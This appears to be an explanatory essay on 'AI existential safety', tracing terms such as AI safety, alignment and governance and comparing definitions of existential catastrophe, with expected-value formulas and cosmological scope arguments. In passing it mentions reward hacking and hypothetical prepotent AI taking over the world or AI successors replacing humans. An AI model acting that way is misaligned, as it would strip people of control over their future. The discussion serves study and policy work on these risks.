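# Existential safety as a way of organising work on advanced AI

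## What existential safety means and where the term came from

AI existential safety is the effort to keep AI technology from posing risks to humanity that are at least as morally serious as human extinction. People who work on it often shorten the name to "x-safety". The term specifies an outcome to avoid but not a method, so it can cover engineers who change how AI systems behave, lawyers who write rules for the companies that build them, and analysts who study what rival companies and governments will do next. The worry goes back at least to the 1960s, but the term came into common use only around 2020, and some funding is now labelled with it.

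Anyone committing money, staff or a career to this work has to decide whether "existential safety" is the right name for it. The same project might also be called "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "AI governance". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries of a field shape what its researchers have to read, who works with whom, and which people governments and the public treat as experts. A foundation that invites proposals on "AI safety" should expect some about self-driving cars. If it invites proposals on "existential safety" instead, applicants will have to explain how their work relates to extinction, and some good researchers will not want to.

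### The terms in plain words

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave definitions in a 2020 post, *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, and they are still a good place to start.

He uses "AI safety" to mean getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size. The term covers both work that keeps self-driving cars from colliding and work on keeping a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human minds, from wiping people out.

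Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what a person or institution wants. A system may try and still fail because it lacks the skill, so Critch calls the trying "intent alignment" to distinguish it from success. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had skills but did not follow instructions, because it had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet. David Krueger, who has long worked on existential safety, gives translation as an example in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. A user who typed "Strawberry" and its French translation, then "Orange" and its translation, then "Apple" alone, could expect GPT-3 to supply "Pomme". Alignment techniques got the model to translate on request, which made it a product that people could use without devising clever prompts.

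People often confuse two other problems with this one. Value alignment requires a system to act in accordance with someone's values, even when nobody has told it what to do. Assurance means establishing, on good grounds, whether to trust the system. Krueger suspects that assurance is the much harder problem, because developers instil goals by trial and error and cannot easily tell what the system has learned.

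Safety engineers also object to this vocabulary. They treat whether a system does what its makers intended as a question of requirements, and whether it hurts anyone as a separate question. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers have confused the two and so treat a system as safe if it does what they intended. The paper rejects the idea that alignment is a branch of safety. A missile that hits its target, for example, does what its makers intended and still hurts people.

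AI governance means identifying and enforcing norms for AI developers and AI systems. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), an academic history of existential safety, gives the example of publication norms, which are rules about what developers publish that keep potentially dangerous models from spreading. Critch separates governance from AI ethics, the debate over which principles developers and systems should follow, because people who work on governance spend more of their effort enforcing what most people already agree on.

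AI strategy means working out which sequence of technical and political steps leads to a safe outcome, given what other actors will do. In an example from Burden et al., the first developer to train a very advanced AI manages to align it, but someone must still stop every other developer from deploying one that pursues profit at any cost. Those developers would have strong short-term reasons to go ahead. In one piece of AI strategy work, Shahar Avin and colleagues designed a role-playing game in which players explore how the arrival of advanced AI might unfold.

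Existential safety is the extreme case of AI safety. It aims to prevent an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or another event that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, though Critch prefers to reserve the term for extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) gives the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Such work counts as existential safety research to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations could lead to an existential catastrophe.

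### How "AI safety" became respectable, and vague

The concern is older than any of these names. Burden et al. trace it to speculation by people such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and wrote about how to build "Friendly AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the boom in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, brought researchers and money into the field.

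In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger writes that the phrase "AI safety" came into use around 2015. He sees this as an effort to legitimise work on extinction risk by broadening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He points to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It lists five problems that researchers can work on without holding any belief about extinction: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well without doing the task), oversight of systems whose work people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

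Three sources support this order of events. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes an early field, from the mid-2000s, shaped by worries about superintelligence, and then a turn to accidents in ordinary machine learning. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues studied the community from outside and also found that it grew from the early 2000s around ideas about existential risk. Brigitte Nerlich, who writes about science and language, gives a similar date in Making Science Public's *AI safety* (2024), placing the start of the "AI safety" wave in 2015 and a surge in news coverage after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

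The first call for proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that began work in 2014, used the sort of softened wording that Krueger has in mind. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described the institute as an organisation that works to mitigate existential risks, but the call, worth $6 million in total, was for research on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial".

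One point in his account needs correcting, or at least qualifying, because the phrase "AI safety" was in use before 2015. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had argued in 2013 for an "AI safety engineering" approach, and Luke Muehlhauser used "AI safety" as an ordinary term when interviewing Yampolskiy about it for MIRI. The phrase became more widely used around 2015.

The motive for choosing the names is harder to check, and Burden et al., who follow the ideas, institutions and funding, do not discuss it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a more innocent account, in which Amodei and colleagues turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical programme. Critch supports Krueger in part. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he recalled that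 people who cared about extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism once talk of safety had become normal. He was not sure that this had been a mistake, since computer scientists at the time found it hard to talk about bad outcomes of any kind. He also suggested reading *Concrete Problems* while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous, and the paper does read perfectly well that way.

But Critch and Krueger have written together and belong to the same small community, so their agreement counts for less than that of two strangers would. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they also give a more mundane explanation, which doesn't require anyone to have a strategy. They observe that most work relevant to existential safety also bears on smaller problems, and that researchers tend to explain it through those problems because they are concrete. Krueger's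 account of why the field broadened its name is a plausible recollection by an insider and probably true of some of the people involved, but it is not an established fact about the field.

The term "AI safety" had become confusing. By 2020 Critch had many times heard people say that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", a claim that baffles people outside the community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have since documented this mismatch more carefully. They argue that many researchers would accept a definition of AI safety that covers every harm from AI systems, but speak and act as if the field were mainly about catastrophes from future systems. People had earlier tried to fix the problem by distinguishing "short-term" from "long-term" safety, but Krueger thought this distinction assumed that the existential risk was far off.

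### How "alignment" changed hands

"Alignment" came into use at almost the same time and was at first the more exact word. A participant in the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* reports that drafts of MIRI's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. The participant remembers Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggesting the word, but Russell told another participant at an event that he had not coined it. It remains unclear who did. A contributor to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* found "value alignment" in a rarely cited 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, and dated the term's wide adoption to 2018, when a widely read newsletter and then a web forum adopted "alignment" in their names.

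According to Krueger, people coined the term "alignment" for the hard technical problem of making a system that its users can safely delegate to, without fear that it will act against them. He says they soon used it more loosely, for any technical work on keeping AI from destroying humanity and even for the community that did such work. Most AI researchers ignored the problem or thought it silly. GPT-3 changed their minds because it was capable but did not do what people asked, and companies had a commercial reason to fix that. Researchers with no particular interest in extinction then began using "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want.

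The meanings of "AI safety" and "AI alignment" have changed quickly. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had become the more popular term and was more specific to existential safety. More recently, another researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is one anecdote, but it fits the rest of the record, and even careful writers still define alignment differently. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, which is closer to value alignment than to Critch's "try to do what someone wants". A grant-maker who finds "alignment" in an application should ask which meaning the applicant intends.

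### Why Critch and Krueger wanted another term

Critch and Krueger put "existential safety" in the title of ARCHES in June 2020. They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda at the time that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. In theirs, they describe how each of twenty-nine research directions might help prevent extinction and what harmful side effects it might have. They focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They did not argue that it is likely. Critch explained in the podcast that he did not want to divide readers over the probability, and that he wanted the report to be useful whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

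His post of the same year distinguished existential safety from AI safety and from alignment. He granted that existential safety is a special case of AI safety, and that a broad phrase is useful for building coalitions, but he objected to telling people that "AI safety" always means existential safety. He also objected to treating "alignment" and "existential safety" as near-synonyms, as several blogs did, and compared them to a knife and a fork, which are both important at dinner but not interchangeable. He said that about half his reason for writing was a concern that progress on alignment, which mostly deals with one person and one AI system, would not be enough to secure humanity's survival.

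The distinction affected which research areas Critch would direct people towards. He scored existing areas for their helpfulness to existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, in which a system infers what a person wants, got 1 out of 10, even though it is one of the most central topics in alignment. Fairness in machine learning, which few people would have linked to extinction risk, got 6. Even if one disagrees with the scores, they show that someone funding "alignment" could support quite different research from someone funding "existential safety" in Critch's sense.

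At least one reader, the blogger jbkjr, changed his mind at once. In *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (October 2020), he admitted that he had always assumed, without examining the assumption, that a solution to alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe. Burden et al. later adopted Critch's definition of existential safety word for word. The term has since become somewhat looser. A contributor to the forum discussion *Don't call it AI alignment* called "AGI existential safety" the most popular relatively unambiguous name for making the transition to artificial general intelligence go well, which is a much broader goal than keeping AI from killing everyone.

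### Who took it up

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute announced a $25 million programme, with funds from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and the community around the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. In the announcement, the institute wrote of "existential risk reduction" and promised a postdoctoral fellowship "for AI Safety", but on its podcast it called the same funding an "AI Existential Safety Grants Program". It later settled on "AI existential safety", which it now uses in the names of its doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships and of a community of academics and other AI researchers, who are invited to meetings and can apply for travel money.

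The funding is large enough to influence researchers' careers. One fellowship pays $80,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, with another $10,000 for research expenses. The Future of Life Institute says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest", an obvious attraction in a field where AI companies employ many of the specialists. The doctoral fellowship was still running under the same name in 2026. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* advertised that round to students, with a November 2025 deadline and five years of funding.

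In practice, though, the Future of Life Institute has used the heading mainly for technical research. *Our work* describes the institute's fellowships as being in "Technical AI Existential Safety", and when the institute decided in 2024 to support doctoral students in US-China AI governance, it set up a separate fellowship with a different name. A funder who wants the heading to cover governance and strategy as well as technical work will have to say so, because applicants will not infer it from the title.

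Not everyone in the field has wanted the label. When Krueger joined the British government's AI Safety Institute as a founding research director, his fellow director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher and not an existential safety researcher. Krueger says "AI safety" has drifted back towards being shorthand for existential safety. But official reports use it for a much longer list of harms, and some organisations have switched to "AI security". Because usage is so unstable, it makes sense for a funder to include a definition in the call for proposals and judge applications against it.

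### The decisions that follow

An organisation that takes up the heading has a run of decisions to make, and the early answers limit the later ones.

1. Which outcomes count as existential catastrophes, beyond extinction itself?
2. How much of the future should count, and does the case for the work depend on people who will live thousands of years from now?
3. Would solving alignment be enough to prevent these outcomes?
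4. If it would not, how do alignment, governance and strategy fit into one plan?
5. Which research projects serve existential safety, and what should an applicant have to show?
6. How should an outsider grade AI companies on it?
7. Where does the line run between this work and AI ethics or everyday AI safety, and what should happen to projects that sit on it?
8. Is existential safety a better way to organise the field than the alternatives?

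## Deciding which outcomes count as existential catastrophes

Some definitions of existential catastrophe include only human extinction. Others also include any outcome about as bad, judged by its moral significance, the loss of humanity's potential, or the loss of expected value (the average value of possible futures, weighted by their likelihood). The definition a funder chooses determines whether "existential safety" money can fund work on dictatorship, extreme suffering or the moral status of AI systems.

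### Extinction alone

ARCHES has the narrowest scope. Critch and Krueger chose extinction because it is concrete and widely agreed to matter. They expected these qualities to keep discussion among computer scientists more focused than speculation about global catastrophes in general would be.

Critch and Krueger's focus on human survival shaped their technical vocabulary. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change. They call prepotent AI "misaligned" only if humans could not survive the result. An AI system that took over the world and kept people alive in permanent captivity would therefore be prepotent but not misaligned. Critch and Krueger accept that a different threshold might make sense where survival is less of a focus. They also mostly set aside voluntary extinction,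 in which humanity could prevent its own end at every step but never does.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the possible definitions and begins by refining the one based on extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Even then, the outcome need not be terrible if our descendants evolve into another species, or if similarly intelligent and sentient beings take our place, on this planet or elsewhere. The refined definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This is a much rarer event than the one in ARCHES, because it would not occur if every human died but sentient AI successors survived.

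Even human extinction in the plain biological sense is a demanding criterion. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI-driven disaster that wrecked the world's institutions and killed billions would still need a further mechanism to kill the survivors.

The main objection to counting only extinction as an existential catastrophe is that this excludes so many other disasters. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although the regime had done most of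 the damage long before. Greaves gives two more examples of excluded outcomes, a nuclear war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence level and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

### Anything as bad as extinction

Critch later gave a wider definition that covers any risk at least as morally serious as extinction. Anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is about as bad as extinction would therefore include it.

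Critch's wording compares other outcomes with extinction, but not everyone thinks extinction is very bad. Greaves lists several dissenting views. On "person-affecting" views, roughly those on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, it is unclear how much is wrong with future people never existing. Some philosophers give so much priority to relieving suffering that an early end to humanity looks less bad, or not bad at all. Others think that humanity does more harm to other animals than its own survival is worth. For someone who holds one of these views, many lesser misfortunes would count as "as bad as extinction". The wording works well among people who already agree that extinction is very bad, which probably includes most applicants to an existential safety fund.

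### Lost potential

Most of the literature defines existential catastrophes in terms of potential. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or threatens "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* has a shorter version, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which the research group Convergence Analysis quotes in its guide to the term.

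Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of existential catastrophe by their relation to "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as is feasible. In the first, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In the second, which he calls permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it, because civilisation collapses for good or progress levels off. In the third, a "flawed realization", humanity reaches maturity but in a way that irreparably wastes most of the value it could have had. In the fourth, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

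Some outcomes can count as existential catastrophes even if everyone survives, which will surprise people who equate existential safety with keeping everyone alive. According to Convergence Analysis, Ord's examples include permanently giving up further technological progress, if humanity could have done far better than it does now. Bostrom suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might also qualify. A foundation that adopts Bostrom's definition would have to treat an irreversible worldwide ban on advanced technology as a possible existential catastrophe, even if the ban kept people safe.

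It is hard to say what "potential" means. Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, and Greaves tries to specify this. If potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, hardly anything reduces it, because hardly any future becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate everyone. Her more serious example is a world dictatorship that people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing. Potential in this sense has not fallen, because the best future is still possible, yet the takeover is just the kind of event that "existential catastrophe" ought to cover.

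"Potential" might instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best available policy. Greaves rejects this too, because many of the feared outcomes are catastrophes because people will not follow that policy. She concludes that the term makes sense only if it means expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say so.

Ord allows for a catastrophe that leaves "some remote chance of recovery". But as Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe, if humanity does recover after a takeover, the loss was not permanent, so it seems odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. It also seems wrong to deny that it was one, because people had very good reason to prevent it.

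### Lost value, in advance or in hindsight

One option is to classify an event by how much value it actually destroys. Greaves thinks this is a reasonable definition, though nobody could apply it with certainty at the time. An AI-backed dictatorship, for example, might look permanent but turn out to be short-lived. The definition also has some strange implications. If someone helps a stranger across the road, and this changes who later meets whom and which children are born, leading a century later to a permanent dictatorship, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd but harmless, because nobody could have foreseen the outcome and so nobody has a reason to behave differently.

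The alternative is to judge in advance, by expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed this in 2015, and Greaves made it more precise. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

Here E(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The fraction α sets how large a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. If the future is worth 100 now and extinction would reduce that to 0, an event that leaves 40 destroys 60 per cent of the value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold but not at 90 per cent.

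Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe now depends on which probabilities are used in the calculation. If they are a person's own degrees of belief, and a catastrophe is anything that lowers them, then a bad day that leaves someone pessimistic about the future is an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are those the available evidence supports, regardless of what anyone believes.

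These still leave a problem with bad news. In a case she calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has taken over the world and people reasonably hope to overthrow it. In fact its AI technology has made it permanent, and only the inner circle knows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent and the future is worth 5, and a 90 per cent chance that it will fall and the future is worth 100. The expected value is 90.5. If people then discover proof that the regime is permanent, the expected value drops to 5. The discovery has apparently destroyed 94 per cent of the value of the future, although people have only learned what was already true.

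The mistake comes from "conditioning", the ordinary way to update probabilities on new information. Greaves replaces it with "counterfactual imaging", which changes probabilities only to reflect what an event would cause, not what it reveals. Finding the proof does not make the regime permanent, so the probability of permanence stays at 10 per cent and the expected value at 90.5. The catastrophe was therefore the takeover, not the discovery. Greaves admits that someone could accept calling the discovery a catastrophe, since this would not lead to any foolish spending. But a field that pays people to look for hidden dangers has good reason to avoid a definition that makes finding one a catastrophe.

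Another option is to use objective chances, as John F. Kennedy seems to have done when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". The chance that a dictatorship will last can be high even if nobody knows it. But chances differ with the level of description. If physics is deterministic, the actual future had a probability of 1 all along, so one has to specify which science supplies the chances, and Greaves thinks this complicates matters too much. Her own choice is awkward too. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the evidence in 2023 already includes it, so it no longer counts as a loss relative to that evidence. One has to judge it by the evidence from before it happened.

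### Four outcomes under three definitions

The figures in the table's last column are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the future is worth 100 today, that extinction would make it worth 0, and that an event has to destroy more than half of that value to count as an existential catastrophe.

| Outcome | Extinction of the human species | Lost potential | Expected value left, and verdict |
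|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing takes humanity's place | Yes | Yes | 0: yes |
| A permanent but comfortable world dictatorship | No | Yes, if free people could have done far better | 30: yes |
| Civilisation collapses and recovers after 300 years | No | No | 86: no |
| AI successors flourish after humans have died out | Yes | No, if their lives fulfil humanity's potential | 90: no |

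The dictatorship is a borderline case. It would not count if the threshold were a 90 per cent loss of value. Someone who thinks comfort is most of what matters might also exclude it, by putting the remaining value at 60 per cent instead of 30. Bostrom's definition requires the same sort of judgement unless the regime blocks technological progress, which would make it permanent stagnation whether or not people are happy.

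The collapse's expected value of 86 assumes that the evidence at the time supports a 90 per cent chance of recovery to a future worth 95, and a 10 per cent chance of no recovery and a future worth 5. If the chance of recovery were only 30 per cent, the expected value would be 32 and the collapse would count as an existential catastrophe, even though civilisation recovered 300 years later. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would accept this. They call a large gain in expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", so the recovery would be a eucatastrophe that made up for the earlier catastrophe.

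Other writers require actual permanence. The EA Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* requires a collapse to be global and irreversible, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that a collapse is irreversible. The policy paper *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses permanence to separate the extreme form of losing control over AI from lesser forms that people could still reverse. The disagreement matters less to funders than it seems to, because they have to act before a catastrophe, when anyone can only estimate whether it would be permanent.

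The definitions disagree most about AI successors replacing humans. Under the rule in ARCHES, this is the worst possible outcome unless humans chose it. Convergence Analysis, in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes Ord's reason for a wider view: humans matter to his definition because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and "humanity" should include any new moral agents they create. Bostrom's definition also covers Earth-originating intelligent life in general, but he warns of a rich future run by machines without consciousness, in which there may be nobody to enjoy it.

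Whether a takeover by the successors counts as a catastrophe may therefore depend on whether they can feel. If the future is worth 90 when they can and 0 when they cannot, and the evidence supports only a 40 per cent chance that they can, its expected value is 36 and the takeover counts as a catastrophe.

### What each definition brings into the field

If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the field consists of work on keeping AI from killing everyone, whether through the system's own behaviour or through people who use it to make weapons. Concentration of power matters only if it makes extinction more likely. Even the case for alignment work depends on what has to survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers a rule of aiming only at the survival of human-originating civilisation. This rule would give no reason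 to work on AI alignment, Ord's highest priority, because AI systems that killed every human would continue such a civilisation.

Permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe under definitions based on lost potential or lost expected value, and probably under Critch's definition. Sienicki and Sienicki list permanent human disempowerment as one of three types of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. Disempowered people might still be numerous and prosperous but have no realistic way to change how the world is run.

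Extreme suffering is harder to classify. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats it as a separate category that overlaps with existential catastrophe. A measure of lost potential gives the same result for an empty universe and one full of torture, since both lose all the good that humanity could have achieved. A measure of lost expected value distinguishes them, because a future worse than extinction loses more than 100 per cent of that value.

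Requiring permanence also affects which outcomes count. Greaves imagines a sadist who, this century, creates and tortures more people than will probably ever live after 2200. Life then returns to normal, so the loss of value is enormous but temporary. She includes permanence in her preferred definition, partly because the case is unrealistic and the outcomes people worry about are lasting. Critch's wording has no such condition, and a funder who cares a great deal about suffering might also want to leave it out.

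If AI systems might replace humans, research on machine consciousness is relevant to existential safety, because whether those systems can feel helps determine whether anything has been lost. Early decisions about the legal rights of digital beings might also make the whole future somewhat better or worse without destroying most of its value. Any definition of existential catastrophe that requires a very large loss of value excludes such changes.

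*Beyond Existential Risk* objects to the threshold for this reason. It splits the effect of an action into two parts:

change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 means doing nothing, and 1 means taking the action. Suppose that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but that its authoritarian rule would make every later period 5 per cent worse. If K₀ is 100, the lower risk adds 1 to the expected value of the future and the authoritarian rule subtracts 5. Anyone who considered only existential risk would choose the world government, even though it lowers the expected value by 4.

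In the forum discussion *Against Maxipok*, one commenter replied that most arrangements that could predictably damage the long-term future would leave it with less than a tenth of its possible value, and so already count as existential catastrophes. Nobody can check this intuition yet. If it is wrong, the field needs to look beyond existential catastrophe, however carefully it defines the term.

### Agreement or completeness

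Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that a bipartisan United States law of 2022 uses the narrow definition of "existential risk", covering outcomes that would result in human extinction, and has a separate term for events that set civilisation back. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* gave a reason why rival governments might also use the narrow definition. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. One law and one forum comment are thin evidence, but the reasoning is sound, because people can work together to prevent extinction without agreeing on what a good future looks like.

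That favours the narrow definition for treaties, laws and joint public statements. Plain words help there too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people who mean extinction to say "extinction risk", as does Convergence Analysis.

A grant programme, by contrast, does not need the agreement of rival governments, and adopting the narrow definition may lead it to turn away good work on preventing an AI-backed dictatorship that nobody could remove. It would do better to name specific outcomes than to ask applicants to reason about potential or expected value. Greaves notes that replacing value-laden language with a description of the most important cases can help to focus attention, though the result is somewhat less broad. A workable list would be human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of people's ability to change who or what governs them. Reviewers could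 keep the expected-value test for cases that the list does not settle.

The programme would also have to state whether human extinction would be acceptable if flourishing AI successors survived, and whether vast but temporary suffering counts as an existential catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's definition settles neither question. It refers to humanity's potential and gives extinction as its only example, so a reviewer assessing a proposal about preventing dictatorship has to decide without guidance whether it qualifies.

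## Deciding how much of the future to count

Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. It would also prevent all later births, and if people could one day spread through space, the lives prevented might far outnumber the lives ended. Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, gives most weight to these future lives. A funder needs to know whether the case for existential safety rests on longtermism, because many donors and officials who would pay to keep their own children alive have no interest in lives in the far future.

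### How far anything leaving Earth can get

Earth's future light cone is the set of places and times that anything leaving Earth now could affect. Light marks its edge, since nothing travels faster. The name comes from a diagram that plots space horizontally and time vertically, on which light leaving Earth in all directions traces out a cone.

Light from Earth will never reach some galaxies, because space is expanding. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) works out how much this puts beyond reach. Gravity holds our galaxy and its nearest neighbours together, but the gaps between such groups of galaxies are growing. In the standard model of cosmology, this growth is speeding up because of dark energy, an unexplained form of energy that fills all of space at a constant density. In the long run, the distances between groups will double every 12 billion years. The
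space ahead of the light keeps expanding as it travels, so if a gap is wide enough, the light never gets across.

Ord measures distances on a map that shows every galaxy where it is today. Light now covers one light year on this map each year. Once space has stretched to twice its present size, light will cover only half a light year on the map each year, and in 150 billion years, when space will have stretched more than 2,700 times, it will cover almost nothing. The total is finite even if one adds up every year for ever:

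reach = ∫ c dt / a(t) = 16.5 billion light years

Here c is the speed of light, a(t) is the size of space at time t relative to today, and the sum runs from now into the infinite future.

A sphere of that radius holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe. About three of them become unreachable each year, and after about 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will still be within reach. A spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could go only a tenth as far, so it could reach a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies.

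Some people take the light cone as the scope of existential safety because everything in it depends on what happens on Earth first. If humanity dies out before anyone leaves, or a permanent regime fixes its values, that settles what Earth's descendants do in all 20 billion of the light cone's galaxies. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. A disaster long after these galaxies are settled might do less damage, since it could not spread between groups of galaxies that have lost contact.

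Ord's figures assume that dark energy stays constant, and cosmologists have some reason to doubt this. Measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which surveys distant galaxies, suggest that it changes over time. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) notes, however, that the strength of the evidence varies with the data and methods used. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated a universe in which dark energy is constant. One of their 20 simulated observers still inferred a change like the one in the DESI results, because matter is unevenly spread. In one of the models in *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026), the universe would probably stop expanding eventually and start to contract.

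A modest change in dark energy would leave Ord's conclusions roughly the same. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on how many galaxies people could reach. The number is enormous in either case, so this uncertainty need not affect a choice between grant applications.

### Why extinction costs more than delay

The best-known argument from the size of the light cone begins as a case for hurrying. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, observes that stars are already burning with nobody to use their energy, and estimates how many potential lives are lost as a result.

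Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes our own galaxy, and estimates that it has 10¹³ stars. A computer built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second. For anyone who doubts that simulated minds are possible, he repeats the calculation with 10 billion biological people around each star and still gets more than 10 trillion fewer lives for every second of delay.

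Bostrom rejects the apparent conclusion that the best thing anyone could do is speed up technology, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. People today can change the date of settlement by years or decades, but galaxies last for billions of years. If the resources lasted a billion years and did equal good in each of them, starting 10 million years late would lose 1 per cent of the total, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point risk of never starting. Since galaxies last longer than that, Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

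Bostrom's estimate looks cautious, if anything, when checked against Ord's later figures. The volume of space within reach shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, so losing 1 per cent of it takes about 50 million years.

Bostrom draws the rule "Minimize existential risk!" from this. Elsewhere he calls it "maxipok", for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, but he thinks many other people should accept it too, provided they add up the good in different lives and do not give future lives less weight.

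He says that the argument can still hold if the future is discounted, but only at a tiny rate. At a steady 1 per cent a year, a benefit 10,000 years away counts for about 10⁴³ times less than the same benefit today, so even 10³⁸ lives at that distance would count for less than one life today.

According to the forum reference entry *Astronomical waste*, people often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the value lost if space is never settled, while Bostrom meant the value lost by settling it late. His argument depends on this distinction.

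### Survival multiplied by quality

Bostrom's rule treats all surviving futures as about equally good. The philosopher William MacAskill disputes this in a series of essays beginning with Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*. There, as in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which he co-wrote, he expresses the expected value of the future as the chance of avoiding catastrophe ("Surviving") multiplied by how well things go afterwards ("Flourishing").

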